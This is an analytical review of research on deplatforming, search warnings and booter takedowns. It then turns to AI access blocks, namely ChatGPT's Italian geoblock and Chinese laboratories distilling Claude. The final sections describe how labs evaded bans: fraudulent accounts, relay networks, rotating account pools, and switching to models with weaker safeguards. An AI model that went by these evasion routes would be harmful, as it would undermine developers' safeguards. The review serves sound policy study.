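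Even so, daily visits are a coarse measure. Someone who used to spend two hours a day on Parler and now spends a minute on Gab counts as equally active. The study also cannot show whether people posted as much as before. It does show that closing Parler did not make its users noticeably less likely to visit fringe networks, at least for six weeks.

Moving was easy because the alternatives were free and already running, and people who expected bans told others where to find them. Buntain, Innes and others tracked interest in the alternatives on Twitter, Reddit and Google, as described in *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot* from TRAILS, a research institute at the University of Maryland. Interest in Gab rose on all three, while people almost stopped sharing links to Parler once it was offline. Gab also became much more toxic as the new users arrived. Horta Ribeiro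 and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe networks at once, which would leave people fewer places to go.

### Smaller audiences, busier accounts

In the days after the January 6th riot, Twitter removed about 70,000 individual accounts, including those of Donald Trump and influential QAnon supporters. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a study of these removals by McCabe and colleagues, published in *Nature* and based on more than 500,000 Twitter users. The share of posts linking to misinformation dropped sharply. The banned accounts could no longer post, their followers had less to reshare, and some people who had regularly spread false claims chose to leave Twitter.

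McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the drop the bans caused, because the riot and the news coverage of it happened at the same time. Misinformation had also declined as soon as Trump won the 2016 election, so some of the fall in January 2021 may have been due to the end of the contest. Because they studied only Twitter, they also could not tell whether people were sharing the same material elsewhere.

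Most ordinary users stayed on Twitter after the bans. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a political survey in late 2020. By April 2022, 443 were no longer active, and only conservative-leaning respondents were significantly less likely to have remained. The bans therefore led some of the banned accounts' likely audience to leave Twitter, but most of it stayed, and the banned accounts could no longer address it there.

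Banned users are harder to track. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues looked for Gab accounts with the same profile names as suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts, then used software to judge which pairs belonged to the same person. The Gab posts they studied date from 2016 to 2018, so these users were reacting to earlier bans. About 59% of the former Twitter users opened their Gab account after their last activity on Twitter, and the rest already had one.

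These people posted more often on Gab than they had on Twitter, but their average number of followers fell from 7,764 to 167. A ban can therefore make someone post more and still remove most of their audience. Someone with the average following on each site would have to post about 46 times as often on Gab to put the same number of posts in front of followers. The averages are only a rough guide, because a few accounts with huge followings can raise them a lot.

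The increase in posting applies only to people who moved. Because Ali and colleagues matched profile names, their sample excludes anyone who gave up or chose a new name. If many people gave up, the banned group as a whole may have posted less than before.

*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared people banned from Twitter with similar people who had kept their accounts. It looked at their activity on Gettr, a copy of Twitter that launched in July 2021. On an average day, 53% of 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of 1,588 verified users who could still use Twitter.

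The second group still had Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day, so this fivefold difference does not mean that a ban makes people five times as active. The banned users seem to have put roughly as much effort into Gettr as the others put into Twitter. Banned users were also more loyal to Gettr. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, bringing many supporters, then criticised it and left ten days later. Many other users quit, but banned users who had joined in July 2021 did not leave any faster than before.

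The evidence on whether banned people become more hostile is mixed. About 60% of the people who moved from Twitter to Gab became slightly less toxic, while 20% became much more toxic. Mekacher and colleagues found little sign that people grew more toxic the longer they used Gettr. People with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents.

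*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, using influencers who would be banned later as the comparison group. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the person were an estimated 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and views of their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. A move to Gab or Telegram cannot easily explain these drops, because the figures don't depend on any one social network. The effect was much weaker for influencers who had received the most attention before being banned. The drop probably reflects mostly casual interest, since devoted followers who know where to find someone have little need to look them up.

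Jeremy Blackburn, a researcher on the Gab study, warns against treating lower reach as success. In Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity*, Blackburn argues that the hardcore followers who stay with a banned person may be the most worrying, and that they may then see more extreme material. Blackburn also notes that much of the planning for the Capitol attack took place on Parler, which was far smaller than Twitter.

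### Kiwi Farms loses half its activity

In August 2022, a member of Kiwi Farms made a false report that sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist. On August 22 the activist launched a Twitter campaign urging Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from DDoS attacks. Cloudflare at first refused, arguing that it should not police content without a court order. On September 3 it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life.

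The publicity roughly doubled traffic to the forum's addresses the next day. By then DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, was protecting the site, but it dropped the forum on September 5. DiamWall then protected it until September 15. By September 18 every address was down, including the one on the dark web, and posting stopped for about a week. The forum returned on September 27, went offline for another week in October when Zayo and other carriers blocked it, and came back on October 30.

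Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years. Their data include 10.1 million posts by 59,160 people from 2013 to the end of 2022, messages from the forum's channels on the messaging app Telegram, and estimates of web traffic. By the end of 2022, posts, threads, active users and traffic were all at about half their earlier level.

During the outages, many members talked on Telegram instead. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Members returned quickly whenever the forum reopened, and activity on Telegram gradually declined. Vu and colleagues found no significant change in posting at Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival.

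Parler's users, by contrast, spread to competing networks. One likely reason is that the longest Kiwi Farms outages lasted about a week each, so members had less need for a permanent substitute. The forum's operators also posted 107 announcements on Telegram, mostly about outages and where to find the forum.

Vu and colleagues conclude that the disruption mainly drove away casual users. They define the core as the 9% of members who had written about 80% of the posts before September 3. After that date, 49% of the core posted again, compared with 13% of everyone else, so they say about 87% of casual users left. That figure overstates the campaign's effect, because they counted everyone who had posted since 2013. Many of the 52,430 casual members, and some of the core, had presumably stopped posting years before Cloudflare acted.

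The number of people active each day is a better guide, and it fell by much less. Vu and colleagues put the drop at about 30% in one passage of their paper and about half in another. The count of people who left can also be too low. The forum stayed partly reachable for two weeks after September 3, so someone who posted on September 4 and never again counts as having stayed.

The evidence on the members who remained is stronger. Core members fell from about 3.5 posts a day to about 3, while casual members kept posting about 2. The forum shrank mainly because people left, and those who remained behaved much as before. Heavy posters were probably more likely to stay, but the gap between 49% and 13% exaggerates the difference.

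Vu and colleagues also say that the publicity drew in many newcomers, who were unusually toxic for their first few weeks. The publicity may well have attracted some people, but their figures suggest that recruitment slowed overall. The number of people who had ever posted grew by about 1,900 in the seven weeks before the campaign, while the forum gained only 1,488 newcomers in the four months after Cloudflare withdrew.

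### Who has to rebuild

Vu and colleagues attribute the forum's survival partly to the technical ability of its owner, who had maintained its software after the supplier revoked the licence. During the disruption, the operators built a system to filter out attacks and moved the forum to a hosting company that the owner had founded. The campaigners were less persistent. Their tweets fell from a peak of nearly 900 a day to below 100 within a few weeks and then almost stopped, and the forum's return did not revive the campaign.

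Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a forum's suppliers is unlikely to work well unless someone also stops the people who maintain it, through arrest, a court order or some other deterrent. They doubt that a regulator could do better by taking the suppliers to court one at a time. In 2022 the companies acted within days, but a regulator would have to assess the effect of each order before seeking the next, which could take months.

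Arresting the owner may not have been an option. The owner had publicly condemned false police reports and other obvious crimes, and Vu and colleagues think that skilled provocateurs stop just short of what would bring a strong police response. Even where police can act, success may be temporary, as when smaller drug markets replaced Silk Road after the FBI closed it. The Kiwi Farms case shows that a capable owner can outlast a campaign against suppliers, though a less capable one might have given up in September. We can't conclude from this case that an arrest would have ended the forum.

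An audience is easier to break up than a committed core because its members don't have to decide to leave. Someone who came across a banned account's posts while scrolling through Twitter just stops seeing them. A core member will look for the new address, wait a week for the site to return and reset a password. That takes determination but very little skill, if someone else can rebuild the site. At Kiwi Farms, a few skilled operators restored access for thousands of people. A skilled person who runs an open-weight AI model for others could likewise spare them most of the work of getting around a developer's restrictions.

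Vu and colleagues could not measure how much harm the campaign prevented, because they had no data on harassment outside the forum, such as police reports. The campaign halved the number of posts, which may have spared some victims, but the people it drove away may have been mostly those who came to read and gossip.

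## Search warnings and DDoS-for-hire: deterring people who seek something illegal

The users of Reddit, Parler and Kiwi Farms mostly wanted company or an audience, and a ban could deprive them of either. Someone who searches for child sexual abuse material, or pays a service to knock an opponent offline, wants something illegal and doesn't need an audience. These people more closely resemble someone who asks an AI model for dangerous help. Companies and police have tried both removal and warnings against the two groups. Warnings are a mild form of friction that makes people stop and read about the legality of what they want, its harm or the risk of arrest.

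### Fewer searches on Google

In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people finding child abuse material through their search engines. In November the companies announced that they were removing it from their results, filtering searches for it and showing warnings. In *Web-based child pornography*, Steel (2015) used Google's public data to track 72 English search terms closely associated with the material, along with 100 terms for legal adult pornography. Searches for abuse material fell by 67% in about a year, while searches for adult pornography held steady.

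The fall began in July, when the story made headlines, so publicity may have frightened some people off before any of their searches were blocked. The companies also removed results and added warnings as part of the same effort. The 67% fall therefore reflects removal, friction and news coverage together, and Steel's data cannot separate their effects.

Steel also checked whether searchers had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not taken similar measures. Searches for abuse material there did not change after July 2013. Yandex is much smaller than Google, so even a modest share of Google's lost searches would probably have caused a noticeable rise there. This is good evidence against a large move to Yandex, but Steel could not see whether searchers had moved to peer-to-peer networks or to Tor, which hides its users' identity and location.

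Searches from the United States on Yandex were 33 times as likely to be for abuse material as Steel expected from overall usage. Because the volume of these searches was stable, Steel thinks the people making them had found an unfiltered search engine before Google's crackdown and kept using it. If so, Google's measures had no effect on them.

### Warnings on a decoy website

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of a warning. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes one that used a fitness website the researchers had built to attract young Australian men. They could not offer abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, so they placed fake advertisements for "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger. Of the 419 people who clicked, 100 went straight to the pornography site's entrance page, and the rest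 first saw one of four warnings. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

Of the people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those warned that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes. A warning that police can trace internet addresses worked nearly as well. Separate warnings about harm to viewers and harm to the women shown were less effective.

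The same group ran two more trials. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised free pornography for anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues returned to "barely legal" pornography and compared threatening warnings with therapeutic ones.

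| Trial | People | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography (2021) | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| Pornography in exchange for a picture (2022) | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| "Barely legal" pornography (2024) | 474 | About 75% | 35–47% |

Part of the effect may have come from the extra page rather than its message. People who saw a warning could turn back there or at the entrance page, while the control group could turn back only at the entrance page. None of the trials included a neutral extra page for comparison. The 14-point gap between the best and worst warnings in 2021 suggests that the wording mattered too, although the groups were small enough that chance could explain some of the gap.

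In the 2022 trial, 215 of the 426 people who saw a warning carried on to the entrance page, and 79% of those then clicked to enter. In the control group, 64% of those who reached the page clicked to enter. The warnings seem to have turned away people who were only half interested, so those who still reached the page were more committed.

Even that group had shown little determination. They had come to read about fitness and clicked on an advertisement, and two fifths of the control group, who saw no warning, lost interest anyway. Prichard and colleagues collected almost no information about the participants, so they could not compare skilled users with unskilled ones. They also could not see whether people who turned back went on to visit a real site of the same kind.

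### Warnings on Pornhub and Google

In February 2021, Pornhub began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched for terms associated with child abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed them to a counselling service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined about 2.2 million browsing sessions in which a search triggered the warning. In 82% of those sessions, the warning was triggered only once.

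That figure doesn't by itself show that the warning worked, because Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning existed, and many people might have made only one such search anyway. Some of the search terms were also ambiguous, so some of these users were probably not looking for abuse material. And the figure counts sessions rather than people, so someone who came back on another device would count as new.

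The chatbot allows a better comparison, because Pornhub switched it off for most of July 2023 but kept the warning. Searches that triggered a warning made up 0.101% of all searches in July 2021, before the chatbot, 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was mostly off. The chatbot may have deterred some searches that the warning alone would not have, although Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording in May and June 2023.

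Few people accepted the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the counselling service's website. Requests also declined over time, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message.

Scanlan and colleagues also identified 5,637 sessions, about 0.25%, in which the user kept searching for abuse material despite repeated warnings. These users devoted an unusually large share of their searches to it. The warning seems to have had no effect on them, the most clearly determined users in the data.

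Most of the offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* said they had never come across a deterrent message, and those who had seen one online had closed the page or carried on. But the police had eventually caught these participants, and anyone who gave up after the first warning would be unlikely to appear in such a study. The interviews therefore show that some offenders ignore warnings, but not how many.

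In February 2025, Google replaced a warning that focused on reporting illegal material with one that stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation of such warnings. Its lead authors work for Google. It used difference-in-differences to compare about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new warning with 372,000 in five countries where Google filtered the results but showed no warning. The new wording cut the share of sessions with a further search for abuse material by 3.8 percentage points, or by 5.6 points when the comparison was limited to European countries.

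This is the benefit of a better warning over an older one, so it is weak evidence of the value of having any warning. About 0.73% of sessions included a click on a source of help. The comparison was also imperfect, because the arrest of a former politician in Denmark, one of the five comparison countries, caused a surge in single searches by people following the news.

Umbach and colleagues could follow people only within one session on Google, so they could not distinguish someone who stopped for good from someone who closed the window and opened Tor. They also acknowledge that the warning does not reach more knowledgeable users who already rely on hidden or peer-to-peer networks. They think its main value may be to stop beginners from reaching those networks.

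### Closing booters

DDoS-for-hire services, usually called booters, sell the kind of junk-traffic attack that Cloudflare had protected Kiwi Farms from. A typical subscription costs $10 to $20 a month. The operators carry out the attacks for their customers, who need no technical ability. Many of the targets are people playing online games.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, compared several kinds of police action against booters. They counted attacks using decoy machines that booters had unwittingly enlisted to relay traffic. They modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, given the long-term trend and the time of year, and looked for periods with far fewer attacks than expected. Five such periods coincided with known events.

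| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Total reduction, in weeks of expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
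| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies each dip's depth by its length. Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then looked for events to explain them, which makes a coincidental match more likely. They are particularly cautious about the Mirai case because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. They found no consistent effect across the court cases they examined.

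By this measure, the largest total reduction came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed it and banned the advertisements after a call from an FBI agent. The booters still worked, but customers had more trouble finding a good one. This added friction for users, much as Reddit's quarantines did, except that existing customers seem to have relied on the forum more than Reddit's members relied on search. Some of the trade later moved to scattered channels on the messaging apps Telegram and Discord.

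Closing a single booter, Webstresser, achieved much less, even though it was the biggest at the time. Police seized its web address and arrested its alleged administrators, but attacks returned to their previous level within weeks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands more than doubled for about a month, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

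The FBI's seizures in December 2018 had a longer-lasting effect because they hit many suppliers at once. The FBI took seven working booters offline, including two of the three largest, and arrested three operators. Customers who switched to smaller booters could overwhelm them, which partly limited displacement. The third large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. One of the seized booters returned under a similar name in March 2019, and attacks began to grow again.

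Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the same operation in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned at a new address. Collier and colleagues note that Kopp's group found a smaller fall, possibly because it did not allow for the usual rise in attacks around Christmas.

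In December 2022, police forces in several countries began a larger global campaign of seizures, which *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, according to *Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge University's security researchers. About six weeks later, attacks had recovered and in some cases exceeded their earlier level. A second wave in May 2023 had almost no measurable effect, and the two major booters survived both waves. More seizures therefore did not reduce attacks for longer than in 2018, possibly because operators had learned to prepare for them or customers had learned to wait.

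Payment restrictions produced one of the clearest signs that many customers would make little effort. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which left some booters dependent on Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite research by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy on the booter vDOS, in which only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Buying Bitcoin takes some learning but no great skill. Some of the other 89% may have moved to a booter that still took PayPal instead of giving up. Despite losing these customers, vDOS probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators.

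### Police advertisements

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters, or DDoS-for-hire services. They warned that DDoS attacks were illegal. No booter closed as a result, and anyone could scroll past the advertisements to the search results.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on UK targets with attacks on US targets, assuming that most attackers choose victims in their own country. They scaled the number of attacks in each country to start at 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each trend.

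| Slope of the trend in attacks | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, before the advertisements | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the advertisements | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Change | −3.3 | +1.5 |

The difference between the two changes is −4.8, which is larger in magnitude than the UK's growth rate before the campaign. UK attacks stayed flat until August and then began to rise again. A court had sentenced a British teenager over vDOS a few days before the advertisements began, but attacks fell for only about three weeks after that case, so the sentencing can't easily explain more than six months without growth.

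The number of attacks stopped growing but did not fall sharply. Collier and colleagues infer that the advertisements deterred new customers but had little effect on existing ones. If so, they would be a useful complement to seizures, which disrupt service for new and existing customers for a few weeks. However, the inference rests on one campaign in one country, and the US is an imperfect comparison because attacks were already growing more slowly in the UK. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports mixed short-term effects from similar police advertisements elsewhere in Europe.

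### Why a warning can work

A warning may deter people in at least three ways. It interrupts an impulse, removes the excuse of ignorance, and suggests that someone is watching. These effects usually occur together, but the studies give some idea of how much each matters.

Interruption probably explains a good part of the results on the decoy sites, where people had formed their intention seconds earlier. In the 2024 trial, therapeutic warnings worked about as well as threatening ones. Compared with the control group, the odds of turning back were three to four times as high with a therapeutic warning and five times as high with a threatening one, and fewer than half of people still tried to enter, whichever warning they saw. If fear of the police were the main reason people turned back, the therapeutic warnings should have done much worse.

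Correcting ignorance seems to matter most in deterring booter customers. Many of them believed that the attacks were harmless and practically legal, and Collier and colleagues think the advertisements worked by contradicting this. The researchers doubt that customers were calculating the chance of arrest, because booter operators interviewed in 2014 were unconcerned about the police. By contrast, buyers in drug markets on hidden networks already know that drugs such as heroin are illegal, and Collier and colleagues cite a study by Ladegaard in which sales in these markets rose after a widely reported court sentence.

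Fear of detection affects some people. After seeing a warning on Pornhub, several users rang the counselling service in a panic that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. In the first decoy trial, the two messages about police and the law were the most effective. But the threat has to be believable. Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which teenagers rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, possibly because the teenagers knew more about technology and thought it was a bluff.

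These measures are unlikely to stop a skilled person who already expects surveillance. Such a person has planned what they are doing and knows it is illegal, so a pause only delays them by a few seconds and a legal warning adds nothing they don't know. A message that their IP address is visible won't deter them if they have hidden it, and may prompt them to hide it if they haven't. The same would apply to an AI model's refusal that mentions the law or account monitoring.

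Police have run fake booters, a tactic that could worry even experienced customers. A customer who hides their IP address may still have to give a booter a payment or the name of a target, and can no longer be sure who receives it. Light Blue Touchpaper argues that the decoys undermine trust in the whole market. But someone with the skill to launch an attack alone doesn't need a supplier and can avoid the decoys.

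## Blocking AI services by country: ChatGPT in Italy, Claude in China

When an AI developer closes its service to a country, everyone there loses access at once, whatever they wanted it for. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023, which let economists measure how people respond when an AI service becomes unavailable. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its reports describe how companies there have obtained it anyway.

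### How Italians lost ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while it investigated the company. The regulator objected to how OpenAI handled privacy and children's access, not to dangerous capabilities. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training models on it, and had no check to keep out children under 13.

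The Garante announced its order on March 31, and ChatGPT stayed online until OpenAI cut off access that evening, according to *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). The order applied to OpenAI, not its users, so Italians who found another way to use ChatGPT were not violating it.

OpenAI used a geoblock, which turns visitors away based on where their connection seems to come from. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, quotes the notice shown to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The block covered only ChatGPT. Users in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that the company's API and Microsoft's Bing still worked. An Italian living abroad wrote that OpenAI had suspended and refunded their subscription, apparently because they had paid with an Italian card.

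The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do by April 30 to get the order suspended, including explaining its use of data, letting people object to that use, and asking users their age. OpenAI restored access on April 28 (Fortune, 2023).

### Did programmers get less done?

Three studies use public activity on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to estimate the block's effect on programmers. All three compare Italians with programmers in other European countries, using difference-in-differences. The earliest, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), came out while the block was still in place. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced it a year later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period.

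| Study | Programmers | Period | Effect on Italians' output | Effect on less experienced Italians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 | Two working days before and after | Software releases down about 50% among users with a listed employer or other organisation | No significant change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised paper | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and after | No significant change | About 8% more likely to produce something on a given day |
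| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The 50% drop in releases was small in absolute terms. A release is a finished version of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an organisation, the chance of publishing one on a given day was about 2.4%, and the block cut it by about 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such users in Italy, so the block led to about two dozen fewer releases over two days. Broader measures of output, such as the number of code changes, did not fall significantly. Releases returned to normal over the next three working days.

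The revised paper measures productivity more broadly, by whether each person did any productive work on a given day and by how many of their proposed changes other programmers accepted. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced. These users became more productive on both measures, with the largest gain two days into the block. More experienced users produced about as much as before, but their chance of closing an "issue" (a bug report or request for an improvement) on a given day fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%.

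Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that taking ChatGPT away helped beginners because it often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023, and beginners, unable to spot the errors, lost time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The revised paper deserves more weight than the first. It covers more than four times as many people and twice as many days, and some of its main results for beginners hold after a correction for chance findings across many outcomes. It doesn't settle what happened to beginners, though, because Bonabi and colleagues found a large loss among the newest quarter of users and no significant change among the rest.

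Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier work's short window, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. But that can't fully explain it, because their own estimate for the first week of the block, which includes the same four working days, is already a fall of about 8% across all users. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner, and it is unclear how much each difference matters. Together, the studies suggest that losing ChatGPT had at most a modest effect on programmers' total output.

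### How quickly people looked for a way round

The first paper also measured interest in Tor and in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. On Monday, April 3, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100, then fell back over the next three days. The use of Tor connections that are harder for websites to recognise rose by about 9% that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, studied public reactions to the block and found users working together on ways to bypass it.

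Many Italians therefore started looking for a way around the block within one working day. It is less certain how many succeeded. Kreitmeir and Raschky first read the recovery in releases as a sign that programmers had regained access. But their revised paper indicates that overall output never fell, in which case there was little to recover from. A decline in VPN searches is also ambiguous, because people would have stopped searching whether they had found a VPN or given up.

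Italy's block reduced some people's use of AI. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied financial analysts, using software that estimates how much of a text is AI-generated. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. One possible reason is that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out. Installing a VPN takes little skill, but an analyst who might be disciplined for it needs a stronger motive than a student at home.

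Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of VPNs by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had one. That assumption is doubtful because search interest in VPNs peaked at the start of that week. If many programmers did regain access, 6.4% understates what they would have lost without VPNs.

They also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that remained available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using only languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using only other languages. They regard these results as similar and conclude that few people switched. Some switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

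The Italian block is weak evidence of how misusers would respond to removal. The people it affected were lawful users with an ordinary need, and they had other ways to write code. They faced no threat of punishment for getting round the block, which would have made it easier to ask for advice in public. The block was also short, so people could wait for the service to return, as they could during the week-long outages at Kiwi Farms. We therefore can't tell how many would have found a permanent substitute or lost the habit if it had not returned.

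### What Chinese laboratories wanted from Claude

For national security reasons, Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

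The laboratories wanted Claude's answers for distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar answers. The answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to companies distilling Claude covertly and without permission.

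Distillation matters for hazardous capabilities because the student model does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. Closing an account stops further collection, but the laboratory keeps the answers it has already stored. If it then releases the student as an open-weight model, people who never had access to Claude can use what the student learned.

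The September report gives much larger numbers than the February one.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
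| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |

In a letter to US senators dated June 10, Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of being behind 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the later total includes all 28.8 million, at least 122 million remain for June 6 to July 31, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's campaign more than tripled in pace after Anthropic detected it, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

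All these figures come from Anthropic, the company doing the blocking, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and cites their conduct as a reason for strict controls on exports of advanced chips. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. But it can count only the traffic it recognised, so the growth since February may partly reflect better detection. The totals also don't show whether any companies gave up after their first ban.

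### Why bans become a running cost

The laboratories generally used relay networks, businesses that resell access to Claude and other American models by passing customers' requests through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with the laboratories' requests mixed with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

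Banning many accounts at once did not stop Alibaba either. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

A company in this position can treat bans as part of the price of access. The extra cost is roughly

(exchanges wanted ÷ exchanges per account before a ban) × cost of replacing an account.

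Anthropic's February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account. If replacing an account cost $10 (an invented figure), the 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. If Anthropic found each account twice as quickly, the laboratories would need twice as many and pay 3 cents per exchange. That might make a small business reconsider, but a company trying to match the world's best models could easily decide to pay it.

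Anthropic's other defences affect different parts of this calculation. It can require users to verify their identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, which makes accounts more expensive to replace. Classifiers that detect distillation let Anthropic ban accounts after fewer exchanges. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes each exchange less useful as training material. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together, much as the FBI got a longer-lasting effect by seizing many booters at once.

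Even with a perfect block on accounts, companies could still buy Claude's output from intermediaries without using Claude themselves. Some relay networks save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations in the same way.

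Making the answers less useful seems to have discouraged one laboratory more than the bans did. Zhipu tried to extract the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, and gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to another American developer's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Friction can change the behaviour of a skilled and determined organisation, but here it largely moved the extraction attempts to a competitor's model.

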